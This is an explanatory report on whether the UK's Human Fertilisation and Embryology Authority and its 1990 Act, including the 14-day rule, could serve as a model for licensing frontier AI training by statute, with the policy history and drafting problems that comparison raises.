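# The HFEA as a model for licensing frontier AI research by statute

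## What the HFEA is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is the public body that licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos in the United Kingdom. It started work in 1991 under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (the 1990 Act), which Parliament has since amended. The HFEA also inspects clinics and laboratories, advises ministers on new science, gives patients information about treatment, and keeps a register from which people conceived with donated eggs or sperm can learn about their donors. Over the past decade, several British writers and politicians have pointed to it, or to the public inquiry that preceded it, as a guide for governing artificial intelligence.

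The 1990 Act combines a ban, a few absolute limits and a system of permissions. It makes it an offence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The absolute limits apply even to licence holders. The best known is the 14-day rule, which bars researchers from keeping or using an embryo after 14 days or after the primitive streak (the first visible sign of the body's axis) appears, whichever comes first. Within these limits, the HFEA decides case by case what to license. For example, a treatment licence cannot authorise an activity unless it "appears to the Authority to be necessary or desirable" for providing treatment, a test that the HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) quotes from the Act. Parliament wrote that test, and the HFEA decides whether an application meets it. Each licence also names a "person responsible", who is legally responsible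 for the work.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. The BBC's *A Point of View* recounts that her committee's 1984 report gave the human embryo a "special status" and proposed a regulator. The 14-day limit comes from the same report. According to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, Warnock wanted a count of days because people can argue about a stage of development.

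### What a licence for frontier AI would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which a computer repeatedly adjusts during training as it processes text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in that process. For language models, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which helps explain why lawmakers have adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply.

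Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before any public release. Engineers who have an unreleased model write the code for its successor are deploying it internally, and a law that applies only from the point of sale does not cover them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Open weights create a problem for an AI licensing body that the HFEA does not face. Embryos are still in a laboratory's freezers after the HFEA revokes its licence, but revoking an AI company's licence does not remove the copies people have already made of its published weights.

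A statute modelled on the HFEA would make it an offence to train or run a frontier model without a licence. It would name a few things that no licence could allow and leave a regulator to judge all other applications. The precedent is interesting because the HFEA must give permission before an experiment begins. Car regulators, by contrast, approve a model of car before it goes on sale and take little interest in what the engineers tried during development. If some of the danger in frontier AI arises during training or internal use, a body that licenses research is a closer fit than one that approves products.

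### Licences and the alternatives to them

A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity begins. A regulator can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or suspend or revoke it. A team that wants to study human embryos must apply to the HFEA and wait for its decision. Four other instruments are often loosely called "regulation" too, but they require much less.

Unlike registration, disclosure, audit and liability, licensing lets an official refuse permission before an activity starts. Under registration, the authorities only learn who is doing what. Most British organisations that handle personal data, for example, pay a fee and go on a public register without anyone first checking whether they are fit to handle it. Disclosure gives the public information and leaves the choice to them, as when a food label lists allergens. In an audit, an outsider checks conduct against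 a standard, as accountants do with a company's books. Liability applies after the harm, as when the maker of a faulty kettle has to compensate someone scalded by it.

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI needs that power. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that the law has relied too heavily on remedies after harm has occurred. They write that foreseeable failures of commercial AI have already harmed vulnerable people, who had little or no recourse, and that quality control in advance would have mitigated many of these injuries and prevented some. Their argument supports checking a system before it is deployed on the market. Licensing the laboratory research itself, as the HFEA does, would need a further argument.

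Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a Stanford group of lawyers and computer scientists, are much more wary of licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examined proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in the United States, and asked whether each was technically feasible and whether any agency could run it. They found problems with licensing on both counts. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a licensing body would need standards that hold whatever people do with the model, and such standards are hard to write. Supervision and enforcement are also hard, and the cost of compliance may protect the leading firms. The group advises against a new "super-agency" for AI and prefers narrower steps such as reports of adverse events. They also observe that the standard categories of regulation are malleable. A register is in effect a licence if an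 official can strike companies off it and unregistered work is penalised.

Their essay also makes a biological comparison that counts against the HFEA one. In 2010 a company announced a cell with a synthetic genome, and commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making pathogens at home. Some called for restrictions on access to the know-how. The feared disasters did not happen, and Guha and colleagues find the alarm about AI and bioweapons similar in tone. They were writing around the end of 2023, and their judgment that the added risk from language models was unclear applies to the models of that time. The difficulty of writing standards for a tool with no fixed purpose does not depend on those particular models.

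### How the comparison entered politics

In February 2016 Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the British research and innovation foundation Nesta, gave a talk to the Alan Turing Institute on which he based the paper *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*. In the paper he called for a public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms and machine learning. He argued that without such institutions informed public trust would not grow, and that without trust the country would forgo much of the benefit. He named human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as fields that had shown how to earn trust and build an industry, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had caused delays. CSaP's *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017) summarises a lecture he gave in Cambridge a year later, in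 which he described commissions that would combine foresight about technology with risk mitigation and public engagement.

Mulgan draws a lesson about public confidence from the regulation of human fertilisation, a narrower claim than a reader looking for an AI licensing authority might assume. The commission he describes can inspect and apply pressure, but the power to inspect a laboratory does not necessarily include a say over whether its work starts.

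The government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2017, and Nesta presented it as the Machine Intelligence Commission put into practice. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who spoke for the Labour opposition in the House of Lords, instead traced the Centre to amendments his side had proposed to the Data Protection Bill, building on work by the Royal Society and others. "The model we had in mind then", he said in a debate on 21 November 2018, was the HFEA (Parallel Parliament, 2018). He wanted an independent body that could "regulate in the context of difficult ethical issues" from research and development. This is the clearest case of a politician using the HFEA itself, including its regulatory role, as a model. He then asked how much of that thinking was left.

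The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its response to a consultation that drew just over 100 replies, gave the Centre the tasks of looking for gaps in the rules, setting out best practice and advising ministers. The Centre could not license, inspect or punish anyone. When Lord Stevenson asked whether it could request information from technology companies, the minister replied that as far as he knew it had no specific power to demand any. It had £9 million over three years, and the Secretary of State agreed its work plan. Its first two projects dealt with online targeting and bias in algorithms, not with who may train a frontier model.

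Most respondents agreed that the Centre should not become a regulator, so ministers were not weakening a popular demand for one. The UK government had promised in its consultation paper to put the Centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", but it made clear in its response that the statutory body would also be advisory. Some charities and academics doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while it kept close links with industry. Some businesses complained that the plans contained too much ethics and too little innovation.

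The minister called the HFEA "a particularly successful body" but set the comparison with AI aside. He argued that people had considered many of the questions about embryology before the science was in use, whereas AI was already operating, "a moving target". People still make versions of this argument. It holds for embryo research, because when Parliament set the 14-day limit in 1990, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for anything like that long. But doctors had been treating patients with IVF for more than a decade when the HFEA began work, so Parliament was licensing an existing trade. The fact that AI companies are already at work therefore does not by itself rule out licensing them by law.

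The Centre was split up without ever getting the promised statute. Early in 2024 it was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, the new name more accurately described its mission of developing tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI. In January 2025 the unit's blog post *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that its staff would move into three teams elsewhere in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A minister confirmed the split that October in a written answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The department is itself now being broken up, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector* by BCS, the professional body for computing, and the minister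 for AI will work across two successors.

None of this counts against an HFEA for AI, since nobody has tried one. But ministers could rename the Centre and then disperse it without asking anyone, whereas they would have to go to Parliament to abolish the HFEA, because it was set up by statute.

### The inquiry as the model

The fullest case for learning from British embryology is Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024). Harding advised Nick Clegg when he was Deputy Prime Minister, then worked in the AI industry, and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. *AI Needs You* draws on the histories of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the early internet, and IVF, which has a chapter titled "Science and scrutiny : IVF and the Warnock Commission". According to its publisher, the book concludes that democratically determined values should guide AI "to be peaceful in its intent;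 to embrace limitations", to serve purpose before profit, and to rest on the trust of society. The treaty is the example of peaceful intent, and the Warnock inquiry seems to be the example of embracing limitations.

Harding, then, chiefly sees the HFEA's history as a model for how to make decisions about AI. A democracy debated a frightening technology in public and settled on limits that most people could accept. She also holds that the resulting legal clarity helped investment, a claim about economic history that needs its own evidence. Such a process could produce an authority that licenses AI laboratories, but praise for the process is not a case for licensing, because an inquiry like Warnock's might hear all the evidence and recommend liability rules instead.

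In *Book Review*, Canon Mike Williams of Exeter Cathedral agrees with her that governments and the public should set the bounds, but finds the examples unconvincing. He doubts how much one country's handling of IVF can teach about a global industry, and notes that the United States took a very different approach. He is also troubled that Britain took thirteen years from the birth of Louise Brown to open the HFEA. Both objections apply more strongly to the licensing body than to the inquiry, because another country can copy a method of deliberation whenever it likes, while a licence binds only those under the jurisdiction of the court that enforces it.

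In *How we can engineer an independent genetics body*, Warnock (1999) herself proposed reusing the inquiry, arguing for a Royal Commission on genetic engineering in people, animals and plants modelled on her own committee. Its meetings could be public, anyone could give evidence, and its findings might in time lead to legislation. Its purpose would be to find out what the law should be, and she left open whether it would lead to a licensing authority.

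Scientists have also praised the system's capacity to adapt. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Response to the Wellcome Trust* mentions AI among the technologies that strain existing oversight, and cites Britain's handling of mitochondrial replacement, an IVF technique that uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain inherited diseases, as an example of good practice. The Academy thinks that many principles of current oversight may still apply to new fields, and that some simply need to evolve. This is a mild endorsement of British regulatory habits in general.

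Other writers draw their precedents from different industries. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, look for lessons in the governance of other high-tech sectors. Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, compares AI with gene technology in Australia, where a national regulator licenses work with genetically modified organisms. The Australian scheme may be a closer match for AI than the HFEA in one respect, because an escaped organism can multiply, much as published model weights can be copied.

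People who want to license frontier AI tend to argue from its dangers. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes to turn the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models but has no regulatory powers, into an independent regulator that would license developers. It would regulate AI above certain levels of training compute and general ability, with the aim of preventing the uncontrolled development of superintelligent AI. In Parliament, Lord Holmes of Richmond has proposed a milder *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*. It would create an AI Authority and require "AI responsible officers", a post that resembles the HFEA's person responsible, but none of its nine clauses sets up a licence. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* records that he was still pressing the government for a bill in June 2026.

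The idea of an HFEA for frontier AI research combines two arguments that have mostly been made separately. Mulgan, Harding and Warnock give reasons to admire how Britain reached its settlement on embryos, while ControlAI wants a regulator with the power to refuse licences. Lord Stevenson came closest to combining the two, but for a body that ended up working on data ethics.

### What the comparison has to survive

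The 14-day rule works because embryologists and inspectors can both count days. Frontier AI may or may not have a quantity that is as easy to measure and that people have as good a reason to care about. Without one, a licensing body would have to rely on case-by-case judgment alone, with no fixed limit like the one that reassured the public in 1990. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported growing calls in 2026 to extend the 14-day limit and was reviewing the question.

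The HFEA has asked Parliament for more delegation, meaning that more decisions would be left to a regulator or minister within limits set by statute. It would like the Act to state principles and let the regulator specify which techniques it can license, so that new science need not wait for parliamentary time. But the same freedom in AI would let a small body make very large choices, and it is unclear why the losing side would accept them. Warnock's committee gave the HFEA legitimacy before it had issued any licences, whereas an AI authority would have to establish its own. It would also face regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees or some other narrow interest. The AI firms would be among the richest in the world and would employ most of the people who understand the models.

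Fertility treatment and frontier AI also differ in scale, place and speed. In its strategy for 2025 to 2028, the HFEA concedes that the rules it enforces assume patients get all their treatment on the premises of a licensed clinic. It says online advice, often from outside the UK, will need a different kind of regulation and, in part, a change in the law. A frontier developer may have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in another and users around the world.

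## What the 1990 Act decides and what it leaves to the regulator

An AI bill modelled on the 1990 Act would have to settle who decides what. For embryo research, the Act divides decisions between Parliament, ministers and the HFEA. Its provisions are layered, from a general ban down to guidance that the HFEA rewrites every year or so.

### The ban and the fixed limits

Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans embryo work "except in pursuance of a licence". The only exception to the licence requirement covers outside firms that handle embryos for treatment under a written agreement with a licence holder. The HFEA therefore only has to show that an experiment is unlicensed, not that it is harmful or unethical.

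Section 3 also lists what no licence can authorise, including breaches of the 14-day rule and placing a human embryo in an animal. Under the Act, the 14 days run from the day the process of creating the embryo began, excluding any time in storage. Section 4A sets the same limit for "human admixed embryos", which combine human and animal material. The Act separately prohibits placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, with one possible exception for preventing serious mitochondrial disease.

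Ministers can make these limits stricter but have little room to relax them. Section 3 lets them prohibit further uses of embryos by regulation, and no licence can then authorise those uses. It does not let them extend the 14-day limit to 21 days, so a government that wanted to do that would have to bring a new bill to Parliament.

### Purposes and necessity

Inside the limits, the HFEA applies two tests to a research project. Parliament worded them differently, and they do different work.

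The 1990 Act limits the aims of the research that the HFEA may license. Schedule 2 lists eight principal purposes: knowledge about serious disease, treatments for it, infertility, contraception, the causes of congenital conditions, the causes of miscarriage, the detection of genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation, and knowledge about how embryos develop. The HFEA may license an activity only if it "appears to the Authority" to be "necessary or desirable" for one of these. Basic research can also qualify if, in the HFEA's view, its results may one day apply to serious disease.

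According to the HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011), the other test is whether any proposed use of human embryos is necessary for the research, and the law forbids a licence unless the HFEA is satisfied that it is. Applicants have to explain why they could not use animal embryos or other kinds of cell. A project that cannot be done without human embryos can pass both tests even if it is merely desirable. Great medical importance does not exempt a project from this second test, so it fails if mouse embryos would serve.

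The necessity test probably excludes more than the list of purposes does. One listed purpose is increasing knowledge about the development of embryos, which almost any embryologist can claim to be doing. The HFEA had licensed 18 of the 24 projects under licence in 2010 at least partly on that ground. The 1990 Act did not originally list this purpose. Ministers added it, along with research into serious disease, through *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, and Parliament wrote the additions into the Act itself in 2008.

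### The person responsible, the code and the regulations

Section 17 of the 1990 Act, in its original wording, requires the "person responsible", who supervises the licensed work, to make sure that colleagues have suitable character, training and experience, that equipment is proper, that arrangements for keeping and disposing of embryos are proper, and that staff follow suitable practices. Parliament did not define "proper" or "suitable".

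Section 25 requires the HFEA to write a code of practice, which gives those words much of their content. The Secretary of State lays the code before Parliament, but the HFEA drafts it and can revise it quickly. The HFEA published the eighth edition of its *Code of Practice* in 2009 and had revised it nine times by July 2016. Breaching the code is not in itself a crime, but the HFEA can take a breach into account when deciding whether someone should keep a licence.

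Regulations sit between the Act and the code. Ministers make them under powers that Parliament has given them. The most sensitive powers are subject to the affirmative procedure, in which ministers must lay a draft before Parliament and both Houses must approve it. Most other regulations take effect unless either House votes to annul them. The Department of Health's memorandum in UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform First Report* lists 29 powers in the 2008 reform: 18 to make regulations, six to make orders, four to give directions and one to make a scheme. Some are "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend an Act of Parliament by regulation, and the Department put all of these under the affirmative procedure.

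Several of the powers exist because the Department could not foresee the science. Ministers can widen the definition of an embryo to cover things scientists have not yet made, and they can add research purposes. Parliament also limited these powers. For example, ministers cannot use the power over the main definition to bring in anything that contains animal DNA, or the power over embryo testing to allow sex selection for non-medical reasons. Ministers seldom legislate under the Act. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 Work packageable things*, a list of instruments laid since the start of the 2017–19 session, has two entries, one of them a response to the coronavirus pandemic.

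The criminal penalties follow the same order of seriousness. Under section 41 of the 1990 Act, someone who does what no licence could authorise, such as keeping an embryo past the limit, faces up to ten years in prison. Creating or using an ordinary embryo without a licence carries up to two years, as does knowingly or recklessly giving false information to obtain a licence. Mixing human and animal gametes without a licence carries up to ten years, although the HFEA could have licensed it. People working under a licence have a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. In England and Wales, prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

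### One application from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to find out why many good-quality embryos fail to implant in the womb. One of the groups licensed in 2010 was studying the same question. The team plans to block certain proteins in 60 embryos donated by IVF patients and observe the embryos for six days.

Parliament has already decided several points. The team needs a licence, because it will keep and use live human embryos outside the body. Six days is within the 14-day limit. Nobody may transfer the embryos to a woman afterwards. The HFEA has no discretion over these points. It would have to refuse a request for 15 days, however good the science.

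The HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* tells researchers to discuss the project with HFEA staff and then get approval from an independent research ethics committee. They must also choose a person responsible, who must complete a self-assessment showing a good understanding of the law. The application fee is £500 to £750. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months if it has all the information, and its Licence Committee considers them every other month.

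Peer reviewers then check that the project meets the requirements of the Act and needs human embryos, in the number and types requested. A reviewer might ask why 40 embryos would not be enough, or whether mouse embryos would give the same answer about these proteins. If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through the protocols. The Licence Committee then makes a decision based on the application, the reviews and the inspection report. In 2011 a lay member of the Authority chaired the committee that dealt with research, to prevent scientists' interests from having too much influence.

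Patients decide whether their embryos may be used in research. The HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022) require that patients receive information about the nature of the research before they consent. The HFEA examines the leaflets that researchers plan to give patients, and in 2011 it reported that it often asked for changes.

If the committee approves the project, the team gets a licence for that project only, for at most three years. If the team later wants to derive stem cells from the embryos to study diabetes, it must apply again. If the committee plans to refuse, the team can require the HFEA to consider its representations first. After a refusal, sections 20 and 21 of the Act let the team ask an appeals committee to reconsider the decision, and then go to court on a point of law, where the judges do not decide whether the experiment was desirable.

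No one has to decide at any stage whether the project could endanger the public. The HFEA described its role in 2011 as making sure that an application is lawful, that donors have given informed consent, and that the use of embryos is justified. A careless embryologist may waste donated embryos, which is serious for the donors but does not put strangers at risk. The risk to strangers is usually the whole reason people want to license frontier AI.

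### An AI equivalent for each layer

The table sets a possible AI provision beside each part of the Act.

| Part of the 1990 Act | Who decides, and on what test | Possible AI equivalent | How hard it is to draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unlicensed work (section 3) | Parliament: is this a live human embryo outside the body? | Nobody may train or run a model above a compute threshold without a licence | Easy, if ministers can move the threshold |
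| Limits that no licence can lift (sections 3 and 4A) | Parliament: 14 days or the primitive streak; no human embryo in an animal | A short list of forbidden acts or capabilities | Hard without something an inspector can measure |
| Permitted purposes (Schedule 2) | Parliament lists them and ministers can add more; the HFEA judges whether the work is "necessary or desirable" for one | A list of purposes for which a developer may train a model | Very hard, because one model serves many purposes |
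| Need for embryos (Schedule 2) | The HFEA, with advice from peer reviewers: would the research work without human embryos? | Would a smaller or existing model do? | Possible for some research, of little use for commercial training |
| One licence per project, for up to three years (Schedule 2) | Parliament | One licence per training run, or one per developer | Moderately hard, because experiments overlap |
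| Donors' consent (Schedule 3) | The donors, on information that the HFEA checks | Consent from people whose writing or images are in the training data | Very hard at the scale of the data |
| Person responsible (section 17) | The applicant chooses; the HFEA checks knowledge of the law | A named executive who answers for training, security and internal deployment | Easy |
| Code of practice (section 25) | The HFEA writes it; the minister lays it before Parliament | A code on testing models and protecting their weights | Easy to authorise, hard to fill |
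| Regulations (section 45) | Ministers propose; for sensitive powers both Houses must approve | Powers to change thresholds and definitions | Easy |
| Appeals (sections 20 and 21) | An appeals committee, then a court on points of law | The same | Easy |
| Offences (section 41) | The criminal courts, with the prosecutor's consent | Longer sentences for crossing a fixed limit than for lacking a licence | Easy for people within the court's reach |

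A drafter could quickly write a ban such as: "No person shall train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations except in pursuance of a licence." A model that takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would need no licence. Doubling its parameters while using the same data would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to apply. The threshold determines who must apply for a licence, but whether more training operations make a model more dangerous remains an open question.

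An AI statute could also easily copy the role of the named responsible person, although the post may be hard to fill. In 2010 the HFEA had 24 licensed research projects at 23 centres, so a project's supervisor could plausibly know what was in every incubator. A frontier developer runs many experiments at once, across large teams and data centres. An executive could sign for all of them, but would depend on reports from other people. The statute would probably have to require deputies with defined duties and give the executive the authority to stop a training run.

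Purpose is much harder to deal with. The embryo team can state in a paragraph what it hopes to learn, and the HFEA can hold the team to that for three years. A developer training a general model may have customers in mind, but the finished model will write contracts, debug software and answer chemistry questions regardless of the purpose given in the application. Guha and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to writing standards. It is a bigger obstacle for a statute that lists permitted purposes, because any developer could truthfully say that its model would advance medical research.

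A drafter could instead license the developer and drop the question of purpose. That is simpler, but it gives up the HFEA's practice of considering each project on its merits. The drafter could also license the training run and control what happens next through conditions, for example that the company may not use the model internally to write code for its successor until the regulator has seen the results of certain tests. This keeps more of the case-by-case scrutiny, but the regulator would be judging the developer's precautions, and the eight purposes of the 1990 Act would not help with that.

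"Necessary" carries over even less well. In the 1990 Act it means that the work cannot be done without embryos, and a competent reviewer can give an opinion on that. The nearest AI question is whether a smaller model would do. For some research, such as a study of why models give false answers, a small model might well be enough, and a regulator could reasonably tell the scientist to use one. But a company that wants to build the most capable model needs a very large training run by definition, so it would always pass the test, and only applicants with more modest aims could fail.

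The necessity test also presupposes that every use of an embryo is morally objectionable in itself, and that only a good reason can justify it. Few people think this of a long computation, which is objectionable, if at all, because of what the resulting model might do. An AI statute would therefore need to test risk instead of need, with wording such as "the Authority is satisfied that the applicant has reduced the risk of serious harm to an acceptable level". This test would be harder to apply. An embryologist can say with some confidence whether mouse embryos would do instead, but nobody yet has comparable grounds for saying how much risk a new model carries or how much is acceptable.

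### Rules, principles and what a legislature can know

The 1990 Act contains both exact rules, such as the fourteen-day limit on keeping embryos, and loose principles, such as the requirement to use "suitable practices". Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, examine which of the two suits frontier AI. A rule prescribes conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol, while a principle states an aim, such as that systems should be safe and secure, and leaves the developer to find the means.

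Rules give developers more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage people to meet the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Principles cope better with change, and they suit cases in which the regulator does not know exactly what conduct would best serve its aim. A legislature can decide separately for each requirement how specific to be. It should specify conduct when it knows what works and expects that knowledge to last. When it knows only the result it wants, it does better to state the result and have someone competent monitor how firms pursue it.

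For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply, and moving towards rules over time. They also want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently. They say they are assuming, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are still new, developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest, and regulators lack expertise and information. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

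Two of the assumptions are in tension. If developers' incentives are wrong, somebody has to check how they interpret a principle such as "develop models safely". But if regulators lack expertise, they will check poorly, and the principle would mean whatever the developer took it to mean. The recommendation therefore depends on the quality of the oversight. If a law made up of principles came into force before the regulator had competent staff, the result would be close to self-regulation.

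British embryo law developed in a different order. Parliament wrote its most exact rule, the 14-day limit, at the start, in 1990, and has kept it. It could do so because the limit rests on a judgment about how people should treat embryos, which legislators can make without forecasting what an experiment will lead to. Most of the fixed limits that people might want for AI depend on forecasts of what a model of a given size will be able to do and what somebody might do with it, so an exact rule is likely to be wrong sooner. The history of the research purposes is closer to what Schuett and colleagues have in mind, since ministers responded to stem cell science with regulations and Parliament put the result into the Act some years later.

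Lawmakers can write some AI rules now without predicting how AI will develop. They can require a developer to apply before a large training run, name a responsible person, report the size of the run and answer truthfully in the application, with criminal penalties for breaking any of these rules. Schuett and colleagues also think that lawmakers could write some requirements as rules from the start. A sensible first AI statute might set exact procedures but only general safety requirements, which the regulator's code could make more detailed as evidence from testing accumulates.

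### The objection to broad delegation

The more general the statute, the more the regulator decides. Under section 5 of the 1990 Act, the Secretary of State appoints the members of the HFEA, and voters cannot remove them. These members decide whether an experiment on human embryos is "desirable", and a Catholic bishop and a stem cell biologist may never agree on what that means. The phrase "appears to the Authority" makes the members' view even harder to overturn in court. Critics of delegation object that people who face election should make these choices, and that a legislature which hands them over is avoiding uncomfortable votes. The objection is stronger for AI, because a committee that decides what level of risk is "acceptable" would be deciding it for everyone.

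In its 2007 memorandum, the Department of Health gave the usual defence of delegated powers, which is that they allow a rapid response within a broad framework that Parliament has agreed, and that Parliament examines their use again when ministers exercise them. The Department was defending its own bill, but the Act supports its main point. Parliament fixed the 14-day limit and the original list of purposes, and ministers need a vote in both Houses to add a purpose or widen the definition of an embryo. The UK Government also wrote in its 2006 White Paper that the Act had let science and medicine flourish "within agreed parameters" and had promoted public confidence, and in its *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014) that the Act had stood the test of time well. Ministers are not neutral judges of their own legislation, so these verdicts are modest evidence.

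The reply is weaker in two places. First, members of Parliament can accept or reject regulations but normally cannot amend them, so they have less influence than over a bill. Second, they vote only on what ministers do, and no licence goes before them. The HFEA gives Parliament an annual report and a code of practice, and has a statutory duty to have regard to the principle that regulators should be transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent.

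That may be enough for embryo research, because the Act limits the HFEA's discretion. Even if a committee misjudges an application, the Act still forbids anyone to keep the embryos beyond 14 days or place them in a woman. If an AI statute listed no permitted purposes and set no firm limit, the regulator would have far more room for error, and Parliament could not claim to have made the important decisions itself.

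The provision on mitochondrial disease shows how to keep the largest decisions in Parliament. In 2008 nobody had enough data to tell whether the technique was safe or effective. Parliament therefore kept the ban on placing altered eggs and embryos in a woman, named the single purpose that could justify an exception, and left ministers to propose regulations once there was enough evidence. An AI statute could do the same with a second, much higher compute threshold, above which no licence would be available until ministers had specified the safety evidence and both Houses had approved it. The drawback is delay, as Parliament approved the first mitochondrial regulations in 2015, seven years after it created the power to make them.

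## Whether AI has a measurable equivalent of the 14-day rule

An AI statute could easily copy the 1990 Act's ban on unlicensed work, its named executive and its code of practice. The 14-day rule is harder to copy, because a limit that no licence can lift must be based on something that inspectors can measure and that keeps its meaning over time. Lawmakers and campaigners have suggested measuring the size of the training run or the abilities of the finished model. Some would ban particular activities outright.

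### Why counting days works

Warnock explained in 2017 that her committee had set the limit in days, rather than by stage of development, to avoid disputes in court. Under a developmental limit, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have argued that it was growing unusually slowly, and every prosecution would have needed its own expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14", she wrote, and everyone can keep records for the HFEA to inspect.

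The 1990 Act does mention a stage of development, the primitive streak, but its appearance can only shorten the period. Researchers must stop early if an embryo develops quickly but get no extra time if it develops slowly, so they cannot use the defence that worried Warnock. The streak is also visible as a groove in a layer of the embryo, and it marks the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells becomes three.

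Counting days works as a measure of development because every embryo passes through the same stages in the same order and at a similar pace. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), embryologists divide the first eight weeks into 23 stages, based on the physical features of preserved specimens. An inspector who knows an embryo's age can tell roughly which stage it has reached without examining it.

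According to Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, the committee arrived at 14 days by taking the start of neural development, at about day 17, and subtracting a few days to rule out any possibility of an embryo feeling pain. The primitive streak also marks the beginning of individual development, since an embryo can no longer become twins after that point. Warnock admitted that the committee could have picked a slightly different number. Chan sees the limit as a compromise between groups who would never agree about embryos, not as a claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. In Chan's view, the exact day mattered less than having a limit with political legitimacy and criminal penalties behind it.

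A numerical limit for AI need not be exactly right, but it has to be close to something people care about and stay close. The 14-day rule stays close because an embryo reaches the same point in its development at 14 days in 2026 as it did in 1990.

### What happened when laboratories reached the limit

Luck also helped the 14-day rule. It gave the public a criminal prohibition, but for decades it banned nothing that scientists were able to do. According to Warnock, until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most lasted three to five. Blackshaw (2021) writes in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* that researchers were satisfied with the limit because it lay far beyond what was possible.

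In May 2016 two teams, one at Rockefeller University in New York and one at the University of Cambridge, reported growing human embryos for much longer than before. The Scientist's *Embryo Watch* describes a new blend of amino acids, hormones and growth factors that kept embryos developing past about day seven, when they would normally implant in the womb, and up to day 13. The embryos' stem cells arranged themselves to form a cavity that biologists had thought resulted from cell death. In Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*, Ali Brivanlou, who led the New York team, says that development was normal for at least 12 days without any contribution from a mother's tissues.

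Both teams stopped by day 14 or when the streak formed. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that they did so to respect an international norm, and that the British team was also obeying the law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is more cautious than Brivanlou about how normal the embryos were. It says the few successful studies reached 12 or 13 days without reproducing every aspect of normal development. It found no study that had gone past 14 days, even in countries that might allow it. Other researchers have grown monkey embryos to about day 27, but the same methods may not work for human embryos.

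Scientists now had something to gain from a later limit, because many miscarriages happen and many congenital conditions begin between days 14 and 28, when researchers can hardly observe an embryo. HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2024) records that in November 2024 a "clear majority" of members supported recommending a new fixed upper limit of 28 days in law. An applicant who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to meet strict criteria and ask for the shortest period that would answer the research question.

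One reason for stopping at 28 days was that researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations after that point, so they have less need of embryos in a dish. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* proposes basing the limit on the availability of alternative research tools in general, instead of on the features of the embryo. It also criticises the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose 2021 guidelines opened the way to dropping the 14-day rule without suggesting another limit.

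Not everyone who accepts embryo research wants the 14-day limit extended. Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, reports the view that scientists should do more work on the first 14 days before asking for more. Warnock "reluctantly" took that position in 2017. She believed that even two or three extra days would teach scientists a surprising amount, but she feared a political fight in which Britain could lose what it had gained since 1990. She wrote that opponents of embryo research could now argue that the rule had survived only because nobody had been able to break it.

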